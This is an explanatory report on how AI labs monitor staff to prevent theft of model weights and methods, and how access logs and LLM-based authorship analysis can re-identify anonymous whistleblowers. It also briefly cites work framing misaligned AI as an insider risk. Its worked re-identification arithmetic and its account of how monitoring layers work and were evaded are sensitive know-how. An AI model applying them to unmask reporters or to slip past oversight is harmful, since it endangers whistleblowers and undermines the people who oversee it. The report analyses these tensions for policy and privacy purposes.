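# Insider-threat monitoring, leak investigations and whistleblower anonymity at AI labs

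## The conflict between guarding secrets and protecting people who report

Insider-threat monitoring means recording and reviewing what an organisation's staff do on its systems to catch theft, leaks and sabotage. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do this because one copied file can give a rival or a hostile government the results of years of work. Labs also tell staff that they can raise safety concerns, in some cases anonymously. Monitoring can undermine that anonymity, because a log that shows who copied a secret file also shows who read the document that an anonymous report describes. The people who search the log work for the company that the report criticises.

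### What a lab guards

A lab's most valuable possession is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can use the model without paying for training. They need only the computing power to run it and a knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and they escape the restrictions and monitoring that the lab imposes on customers. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a lab can guard against theft by keeping them on a few servers and watching for large transfers.

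Training methods are harder to secure than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND work to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. They found these spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Some fit into a few lines of text, and experts at the study's workshop said that even transformative ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains, given the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a lead in methods can replace a good deal of hardware.

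Labs also guard unreleased information, such as test scores, accounts of incidents and product plans. This material may matter most to the conflict with reporting, because safety concerns are so often about it. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), includes eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who told reporters in April 2025 that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. A security team would see that disclosure as a leak of confidential information, while a reader worried about those models would see it as a warning.

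An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, on purpose or by mistake. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) takes the US government's definition from the National Insider Threat Task Force. It covers anyone who uses such access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm national security, and the paper explains that this includes insiders who believe they are acting rightly. Applied to a lab, the idea covers both an engineer who sells model weights and an engineer who passes a worrying test result to a newspaper, and the same team may well look for both.

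One insider can do so much damage because many outer defences do not stop someone who already has a badge and a password and knows where things are. RAND's framework has five security levels, and only the third and above aim to withstand a disgruntled employee. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a lab at the second level. Ordinary employees' access varies from lab to lab. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that its weights and much of its most sensitive work sit elsewhere, under stricter controls. Labs now hire professionals to counter the insider risk. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to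 fight state espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff.

### Who reports, and to whom

A reporting employee is a staff member or contractor who raises a safety concern, inside or outside the company. The law does not always treat contractors like staff, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls their coverage a central question for whistleblower protection in AI. The concern may be a dangerous capability, a skipped test or, quite often, poor security. AsiaOne describes OpenAI staff who complained to top leaders and the board that lax controls would let foreign governments obtain the company's technology. Some people who report therefore want the company to guard its secrets more closely.

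Most reports probably start inside the company. In *Call on AI companies*, a post that urges labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, campaigners wrote that they expect staff to flag most risks internally first. A manager is the obvious person to tell, and for many problems that is enough. An internal hotline lets staff bypass a manager who is part of the problem. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported, and it also pointed to a safety and security committee led by board members and company safety leaders. In principle, a board can overrule the executives whose decisions a report questions.

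An employee can report to a regulator outside the company. The European Union's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a secure inbox from people with a professional connection to AI providers, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them answer follow-up questions without giving a name. The Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires identification and contact details.

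Outside evaluators, firms that a lab invites to examine its models or its compliance with its own rules, are a newer kind of recipient. They learn things from employees during ordinary work, which makes it harder to distinguish reporting a concern from answering a question. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends private interviews that are "credibly anonymous", because employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may fear that speaking openly to a reviewer would breach them. This distinction came into dispute in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff over their handling of sensitive information, including its technical contact with the evaluator METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three deny leaking to the press or acting improperly with METR,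 and that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

AIWI selected 30 cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen concerned AI safety, and in most of those the press was the main route to the public. The selection is weak evidence of how often staff report through other channels, since a concern that a manager resolves quietly does not become a news story.

An employee who writes to EU authorities or a newspaper about a restricted document has usually read it on the lab's own systems. The lab keeps its records of that access, whoever receives the report.

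### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and promises not to tell others, though Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* adds that the reporter may consent to disclosure. The recipient of an anonymous report does not learn who wrote it. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes that without a name, the recipient struggles to clarify the circumstances and usually cannot get back to the reporter. A two-way inbox like the AI Office's solves much of this problem.

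Suppose a lab keeps the results of a failed safety test in a file in a restricted folder. Fourteen people open the file, and a week later the hotline receives an unsigned report about the test. The hotline's staff don't know who wrote it, but a security analyst can find the fourteen names in the access log, which records which account opened, changed or copied each file and when. These fourteen people are the report's anonymity set, the group who could have written it given what the searcher knows. If the report includes a figure that was in the file for only one afternoon, the set may shrink to two people.

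Nobody in this story has broken a promise. The hotline did not know the employee's name, so it could not reveal it, and the analyst never promised anything. If the employee had signed the report in confidence, the recipient could have checked the facts with the employee, without asking security who had read the file, and would then have had a duty to keep the employee's name secret. But that duty would bind only the recipient. Other people hold the log, and it points to the same fourteen accounts whether the report is anonymous or confidential. The analyst is doing re-identification, which means using other information to work out who wrote an anonymous report.

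Demand for something stronger dates back at least to the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which thirteen current and former employees of leading labs asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" to reach boards, regulators and an independent organisation. Employees can check for themselves that such a process hides their identity, without having to trust the company. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

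### Why both aims concern public safety

The public has a stake in monitoring as well as in reporting. A lab can refuse a customer's request for help with a cyberattack and close the account. If someone steals the weights and runs a copy, the lab can do neither, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND therefore treats danger to public safety, alongside commercial value, as a reason to keep a model's weights secure.

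Suppressed warnings do their damage more slowly. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that labs know much about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and that without effective government oversight, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, went further and concluded that for now labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates the labs' control, because staff have sometimes disclosed information themselves. AIWI records that after an anonymous Meta employee disclosed an internal policy allowing the company's chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually", Meta revised the policy and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Without the disclosure, the policy might have stayed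 in force without the public knowing about it.

The letter's signatories accepted that reports should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should try it first. It is unclear, however, whether such a channel can exist inside a company that closely monitors its staff.

### The conflict as an argument

Stated as briefly as possible, the difficulty has four steps:

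1. Catching theft needs records of who touched what.
2. Those records often suffice to identify the author of a report about restricted matters.
3. Whoever may search the records can therefore identify the author.
4. So a promise of anonymity is only as strong as the limits on searching.

People with access to monitoring records may learn who made a report even when they are acting in good faith and looking for something else. An analyst checking a restricted folder's access records for a thief will also see the reporting employee's name. A leak investigation, an inquiry into who passed information to someone not authorised to have it, may accidentally identify the author of an internal report.

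Labs need access records because insiders have legitimate access. A break-in can trip an alarm, but an employee opening a file looks like normal work, so only the pattern of access over time reveals a theft. RAND places access logs at the lowest of its five security levels, as something even a modest programme should have. However, a lab might prevent some theft without monitoring individuals so closely, by letting staff use model weights only through interfaces that resist copying and by capping how fast data can leave the servers.

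Records can identify a whistleblower most easily when few people know the information. Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* warns that anonymity "is not absolute protection" in such cases, and tighter security reduces the number of people who know. Labs have the tools to match leaks to people at scale. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages, email and documents to find who had access to leaked information. However, access logs may point to the wrong people, because secrets also spread through conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, and the whistleblower may never have opened the file.

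A person who can search identifying records without anyone else's approval can find out who a whistleblower is. A lab could instead require several people to approve each search, much as RAND recommends multiparty authorisation for sensitive access to model weights.

Even if a company runs its hotline faultlessly, removes every name from the reports it receives and trains its staff in discretion, the author of a report is still exposed if the security team can search the access records at will. The law protects an employee from retaliation when the content and recipient of a report qualify it as a protected disclosure. This protection doesn't replace limits on searching the records, even if it keeps a named employee safe from punishment, because it takes effect after the name is known and the hotline promised anonymity.

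## What AI labs monitor and the thefts they are guarding against

Security staff at a lab usually draw on several kinds of record, which different products collect for different reasons. One of the fullest public descriptions of such a system is in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it, so prosecutors set out Google's measures in detail. Google logged its employees' badge scans, logins and file transfers. It gathered the badge and login records in one database, where software and analysts looked for malicious activity.

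### The layers of monitoring

Servers that store documents, code repositories or model weights automatically log access to them, and in many systems viewing a file is enough to create an entry. The system's administrators and the security team can search the whole log. Managers usually cannot, although some office software shows a document's editors who has viewed it. Access logs would show an engineer opening hundreds of files from other people's projects, or an account copying weights from a server it has never used before.

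Labs seldom publish how long they keep such logs. Microsoft's standard audit service keeps entries for 180 days unless the customer pays for longer. A 2021 White House memorandum requires US government agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. In December 2023, Google could still look up uploads that Ding had made 19 months earlier, so it evidently keeps some records for at least that long.

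Data-loss prevention software inspects files and messages as they leave company systems. It compares them with known confidential documents or with patterns such as a "restricted" label, then blocks, flags or logs any match. The alert goes to a security analyst and may include the passage that triggered it, so the analyst sometimes reads part of what the employee wrote. Companies often keep alerts for as long as an investigation might need them. The software is designed to catch employees who send work files to a personal account, most often through carelessness.

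A company needs endpoint telemetry to detect someone copying a file to a USB stick, because the copying doesn't involve the network. A small program on each work laptop reports which applications start, which files appear or move, which devices someone plugs in and which connections the laptop makes. The security team sees these reports, and in many cases so does the outside firm that supplies the program. The reports are typically kept for a few weeks to six months. A work laptop also holds a good deal that has nothing to do with theft. The Wire China described how Ding used the notes application on his Google laptop for his personal life as well as his job, including for a summary of a self-help book.

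Companies can monitor network traffic by recording only which device connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent, or they can inspect the content too. Most traffic is encrypted, so a company that wants the content installs its own certificate on staff laptops, which lets a server between the laptop and the website decrypt each page, check it and encrypt it again. Network engineers and security analysts can see the results. Companies can keep the connection records for months, but full copies of traffic take up so much storage that the White House memorandum calls for agencies to keep only 72 hours of them.

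Monitoring how much data leaves the network, without inspecting its contents, is nearly enough to detect the theft of weights. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a transfer that large stands out. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than nine days.

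Chat and email archives hold the full text of what staff write to one another. Administrators can search them by keyword, usually at the request of lawyers, the personnel department or security. Company policy determines how long messages are kept, which may be years, and a company facing a lawsuit must stop deleting anything relevant. Archives seldom reveal a theft in progress. Investigators use them afterwards to show that someone was negotiating with a rival, or to trace a leak, as OpenAI's security team did using a custom version of ChatGPT.

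Badge and printer records are an older form of monitoring. A badge reader records the card, the door and the time, and the team that runs the building keeps the list. A print server records the account, the file name, the number of pages and the time. These entries are small, so companies have little reason to delete them quickly. They would show that an employee had printed design documents at midnight or entered a room they had no reason to enter. Google also compares badge scans with logins. If an employee's badge opens a door in one place while their account connects from another, the system generates what Google calls an "Impossible Location Signal" and notifies the security team.

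Behaviour analytics software uses all these records to establish what is normal for each account and for people in similar jobs. It then scores departures from that norm, such as activity at a new hour, access to an unfamiliar folder or a larger download than usual. Some companies add personnel data, such as a resignation or a poor review. The software needs at least several months of history to calculate the scores, which an insider-risk team sees. The aim is to catch a slow theft in which no single act looks alarming.

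Such scoring can flag far more innocent people than thieves, because thieves are rare. If a lab has 3,000 staff, two of whom steal something in a given year, software that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people each week will produce about 30 false alarms a week, or more than 1,500 a year. An analyst has to investigate each alarm by examining what the person has been doing. An employee who has become worried about another team's safety test and started reading about it is likely to be among the 30 people flagged that week.

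### The records that one internal report creates

Suppose an employee reads an evaluation report about a failed safety test, then uses a work laptop to fill in the web form that serves as the company's internal hotline. If the company uses all the layers above, this would leave roughly the following records.

| What the employee does | What the systems record | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
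| Enters the office | Badge number, door, time | Building security |
| Signs in on the laptop | Account, device, internet address, use of a second login factor | IT and security staff |
| Opens the evaluation report | Account, file name, time of viewing | Administrators of the document system, security staff |
| Reads it | Program in use and any temporary copy on the laptop | Security staff, often the software's supplier |
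| Opens the hotline's page | Site, time, amount of data sent, and the page's content if the company decrypts traffic | Network and security staff |
| Submits the form | An alert, if the text or an attachment resembles a restricted file | Security analysts |
| Goes back to work | A changed behaviour score, if the file lay outside the employee's usual work | Insider-risk team |

The hotline records the text of each message, the time it arrived and often the internet address of the network it came from. If the hotline were an email address, the company's mail archive would also hold the whole message under the employee's name.

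The systems create these log entries for everybody, all day, whether or not anyone is under suspicion. Some logging systems can replace names with codes, and the law in some countries limits what an employer may record, but most commercial products log a named account by default.

### What labs disclose about their controls

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It recommended that labs gather all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, harden the interfaces through which staff use the weights, and set up an insider-threat programme. Much of this advice is meant to make theft harder, and only part of it involves monitoring people.

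Labs have since adopted some of the list, along with RAND's vocabulary. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched the capabilities the company considers dangerous to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put more than 100 security controls in place for its strongest model, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. It also said that this standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, a considerable exception because insiders who understand the lab's defences are the most likely to succeed.

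In a June 2024 article about its research systems, OpenAI said that staff request access to sensitive resources, some grants need several people's approval, and permissions expire. The *Financial Times* reported a year later that, after fears of foreign spying, OpenAI had added fingerprint checks at some doors, kept its most valuable technology on isolated computers, and barred systems from reaching the internet without specific approval.

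These disclosures are fairly informative about weights but much less so about how the labs monitor employees, including what the software on their laptops collects, who may search that data, and when the company deletes it. The labs' recruitment is somewhat more informative. OpenAI has advertised for insider-risk investigators who analyse unusual activity and work with other departments, and Constantin reported that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for similar roles.

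Lawmakers have focused mostly on preventing theft from labs. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists insider threats among the risks that signatories should guard against. But the California law does not require a lab to publish who may search its employees' records, so a lab can comply without giving employees enough information to judge whether they can rely on a promise of anonymity.

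### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and his job gave him legitimate access to the files he took. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account, covering the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

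Google had all the monitoring that prosecutors later listed, but nobody there noticed Ding's uploads for a year and a half. Prosecutors said that converting the material to a different format first helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed when he uploaded more files in December 2023, this time from China and to a second personal account. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files.

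Google reopened the matter only after learning, on about 29 December, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. He had resigned three days earlier. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the whole year of uploads. He already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

On the same day, investigators watched footage from the entrance to his building that showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. Badge scans in California from an employee working in China are close to the pattern Google built its Impossible Location Signal to detect, but prosecutors did not mention any alert from it.

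Google uncovered the theft through a log of uploads to outside accounts. It did not need to know which documents Ding had read, and nothing in the indictment suggests that it read his messages to find him. How long Google kept the log and when it searched it mattered more than how broadly it monitored staff. If Google had deleted its upload records after 12 months, it would have lost the first seven months of the theft. On 8 December it had a confirmed upload by Ding and a log that went back far enough to show the earlier ones. A search of his uploads that day, which a second manager could have approved within the hour, would have uncovered the rest of the theft three weeks earlier.

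In March 2024, Ding faced four counts over more than 500 files, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The 2025 indictment raised this to 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of all of them in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

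Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day, with two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that insiders steal AI technology, but weaker evidence of state espionage, the danger that officials and labs most often cite to defend close monitoring. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for so long, Google's many layers of security were less effective than their number suggests.

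### xAI and a departing engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential material about its Grok models to a personal device in July, around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI shares and shortly before he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. By xAI's account, a routine review of logs from its data-loss software revealed the copying within three weeks, and Li admitted taking files when the company confronted him. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

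If xAI's account is right, a record of outgoing transfers was again enough to reveal the copying. Li resigned within days of the alleged copying, and Ding gave notice while Google's logs still held the evidence of his uploads. A lab that reviewed only the outgoing transfers of departing employees would therefore probably have caught both, without scoring the behaviour of everyone who stays.

Such a review would miss a researcher who memorized a training method and left with it, because that creates no entry in the upload log. Both cases concern people who took files. To find the source of a memorized method, a lab would want to know who had read about it. This is the best argument for keeping detailed records of reading as well as copying, but these are also the records that most readily expose a whistleblower.

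### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The OpenAI case of autumn 2026 concerns the theft of spoken information. On 30 September, staff found a recording device in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that OpenAI notified the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

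OpenAI's statement did not explain why staff looked behind the television, so it is unknown whether any record led them to the device. More is public about how the company and the FBI linked it to Alfozan. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed him near it about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, that camera filmed him entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

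Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarised the complaint, which also cites questions the engineer allegedly typed into software. Prosecutors allege that between mid-August and mid-September he asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives and outside partners met. They also cite prompts about building and hiding a recorder, entered through a chatbot account associated with his wife. Some of these allegedly included the unique hardware address of the device that OpenAI found. Prosecutors did not name the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, the evidence came from OpenAI's customer records, and a lab that can search such records has a source of information about its employees and their families that few other employers have.

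Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a motion in which his lawyer said the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. The magistrate judge released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January 2027.

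Whatever the jury decides, the defences that would have mattered here were physical ones at the room itself. A badge lock would have kept out an engineer with no right to be there, a camera would have filmed the installation, and regular sweeps for devices might have found the recorder before it captured anything. A complete record of the documents each OpenAI employee had opened would not have revealed a microphone behind a television. The log of the engineer's questions to the productivity tool also helped, but mainly after investigators had a suspect and could search under his name.

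## How access logs can identify the author of an anonymous report

Someone trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report has no name to start with, unlike the FBI in the recorder case, and so works by elimination. Each record rules some people out, and those who remain are the report's anonymity set. Simple arithmetic shows how much each record narrows this set and how often the last person left is not the author.

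### From 3,000 people to five

A hypothetical lab with 3,000 staff receives an unsigned hotline report about a failed safety test. The details match one evaluation document. The document's permissions list has 180 people on it, and the access log shows that 60 of them opened it. A security analyst guesses that people report soon after reading, and keeps the 24 who opened the document in the ten days before the report arrived. The report also repeats an unusual phrase from the document. A search of the chat archive finds the phrase in messages from five of the 24.

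This kind of narrowing is usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the group, so identifying one person among N equally likely people takes log2 N bits, or about 11.6 bits for 3,000 people.

| Record the analyst uses | People left | Bits still needed | Bits this record supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff list | 3,000 | 11.6 | |
| Permissions on the document | 180 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Access log | 60 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
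| Access log, last ten days only | 24 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Chat archive, unusual phrase | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The analyst now has about 9.2 of the 11.6 bits. The permissions list contributed the most, and a lab would have that list even if it monitored nobody, because it has to decide who may open a restricted file. The chat search contributed more than either use of the access log, but it was the most intrusive step because it meant searching people's messages to one another.

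### How likely the top suspect is to be the author

If the analyst has no reason to suspect any of the five more than the others, each has a 20% chance of being the author. Usually there is a reason. For example, one of them may have complained to a manager about the same test, leading the analyst to judge this person four times as likely to have written the report as each of the others. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, each person's probability is their weight divided by the total. The weights are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the top suspect has a probability of 4/8, or 50%, and the others have 12.5% each.

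That calculation assumes that the author is one of the five, but the author may have heard about the test over lunch and never opened the document. If there is a 20% chance of this, the five share the remaining 80%. The top suspect's probability falls to 40% and the others' to 10% each, so the top suspect is probably not the author. Evidence that only compares the five with one another cannot raise any of them above 80%.

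Each narrowing step can also discard the true author, so the shortest list, though it looks the most precise, is the most likely to omit them. An employee might wait a month before reporting, or might never have used the phrase in chat. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of keeping the author, the chance that the author survives all four is only 66%, and the probability that the top suspect is the author drops to 33%.

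These errors are more likely to fall on some staff than others. In the example, the top suspect was given extra weight for raising the problem openly with a manager, which is what companies usually ask people to do first. The errors also do little to protect the author. A manager who quietly sidelines all five suspects has an 80% chance of including the author, and will punish at least four people who didn't write the report.

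### Reality Winner and the six people who printed a report

US court papers from 2017 describe one such search. That May, someone mailed a top-secret National Security Agency (NSA) report to the news site The Intercept. According to The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017), its journalists did not know who had sent it. On 30 May, The Intercept contacted the NSA about its planned story and gave the agency a copy of the report.

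*Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI agent's sworn account, describes the investigation that followed. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. The agency therefore checked who had printed the report, a much smaller group than those who could read it, and found six people. It then examined their desk computers and found email contact with The Intercept on only one, which belonged to Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor in Augusta, Georgia. When the FBI questioned her at home on 3 June, she admitted printing the report and mailing it. She pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

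Winner's emails to The Intercept were weaker evidence than they first appear. *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) dates them to 30 and 31 March, more than a month before the leaked report existed. She had apparently asked for transcripts of a podcast, and The Intercept confirmed her subscription. If one employee in 20 had ever emailed The Intercept, the chance that at least one of five innocent people had done so would be 23%. If another of the six had sent the document, the same audit would still have pointed to Winner.

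Other records in the application were stronger evidence against Winner. She had run searches on 9 May that led her to the report, whose subject was unrelated to her job, and she printed no other intelligence report that month. A journalist had also told another contractor that the envelope bore an Augusta postmark, and that contractor contacted the agency. Journalists had therefore disclosed both the postmark and the creased pages while trying to verify the document.

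The agency audited its own systems, and the FBI's first application to a judge already included the findings. A lab can search its own records the same way, and it doesn't have to involve the police if the report was internal.

An author who makes more than one disclosure is much easier to find. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, Johnson (2026) set out the FBI's allegation that Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, passed classified reports to *The Washington Post*. The newspaper published five articles based on classified reports between October 2025 and January 2026. Perez-Lugones had allegedly printed or viewed the relevant report one to six days before each article.

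Five such coincidences together are strong evidence, though one means little. If 24 people read the first document in time, and each innocent reader had a one-in-four chance of also having read each of the four later documents in time, the expected number of innocent people matching all five would be 0.09. The same arithmetic applies to an employee who sends a hotline several reports over a year, and to one who uses a two-way anonymous inbox, where each answer to a follow-up question can add a detail that fewer people knew.

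### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

The NSA knew which document it was looking for. When a news article paraphrases a document, or an anonymous report describes a problem in the author's own words, an investigator first has to find the matching document among perhaps millions, a task language models are good at.

OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks. The tool takes the text of a news article and returns the files and channels that contain the same information, along with who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarizes a report that The Information published in early 2026.

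The account comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, and there is no known case in which the tool identified anyone. The tool's design is also uncertain. The Decoder suggested that it might be built on an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers had described publicly. That agent lets staff query company data in ordinary language and draws on Slack messages and Google Docs.

A list of people who had access corresponds to the 180 in the worked example. Palazzolo's original report, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, described the tool as comparing articles with access logs, which would give a list closer to the 60 who opened the document. If the best match is a Slack channel with 900 members, investigators still have 900 people to consider.

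The tool's main effect is probably to save time. If tracing one article took an analyst days, a company would do it only for serious leaks, but with a search that takes minutes it can trace every article. The same software would work just as well, without changes, on the text of a hotline report, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI has used it this way.

### Identifying an author from the writing

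Writing style and subject matter can narrow the set further, or be used instead of an access log. Researchers could identify authors by style before language models existed. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work that was over 90% accurate among 50 candidates and 25% accurate among 100,000. That work needed several thousand words of text and hundreds of hand-chosen features of style.

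Newer models can sometimes identify an author from very little text. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage, and it named her as the most likely author. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reported the same result for a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Semafor writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), but he used a passage from his published book, which the model may have seen in training. The model could not identify people who had published little under their own names.

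Labs have years of messages from most of their employees, which they can compare with the writing in an anonymous report. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how much a larger archive helps identify a writer. Their system, built on GPT-4.1, judged whether news articles were by particular suspects, and half the articles came from unrelated writers. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of true matches found. With one suspect, the score rose from 0.67 with ten writing samples to 0.83 with 500. With three suspects, it rose from 0.31 to 0.60. With ten suspects, it reached only 0.36 even with the full archive. The gains levelled off at about 300 samples, fewer than most office workers have in their sent mail.

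Without writing samples from the candidates, models do little better than guessing. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, gave three small open models blog posts, ten per author, and a list of author labels. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, compared with 33% and 7% for random guessing. Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that was about 85% accurate with ten candidates and one sample from each, but it was tested on film reviews and blogs, where people write more freely than they do at work.

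**Colleagues are hard to tell apart.** *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) is the closest study to the worked example, because its model had to choose among five candidates. The model was given only titles and abstracts, drawn from more than 12,000 scientific papers, and picked the right author 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the comparison with humans probably overstates the model's ability.

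The model did best when the other four candidates worked in unrelated fields. Its shortlists then averaged 1.8 names and included the author 84% of the time. When the candidates' research overlapped most closely, its shortlists averaged 2.8 names and included the author about 51% of the time, slightly below the 56% expected from picking 2.8 of the five names at random. Five people who have all read the same evaluation document and discussed it in chat are much more like the second group. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) had already described how attribution can pick the wrong person because their other writing covers the same topic.

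Claude made a related error when Piper tested messages that a friend had written in a private chat group. It didn't name the friend but named two other members of the group, including Piper. People who talk to one another every day pick up the same writing habits, and so do coworkers.

The best evidence about office email comes from *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026), which tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a particular person's writing well enough to fool six authorship-checking methods. One of its datasets held 345 texts by 76 employees of the energy company Enron. The imitations mostly failed. One method, LUAR, rejected them 69% more often than it rejected real emails by a different employee. Since it cannot reject more than 100% of imitations, it can have rejected at most 59% of those real emails (1 divided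 by 1.69), so it wrongly matched at least 41% of them to a colleague. If investigators used a method with that error rate to check four innocent suspects, it would wrongly match one or two of them on average.

**The author may not be among the suspects.** A method that works well when most comparisons are true matches can fail when few are. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo 200 pairs of newspaper articles and asked which pairs shared an author. The matches it declared were right 90% of the time when three quarters of the pairs shared an author, but 46% of the time when a quarter did.

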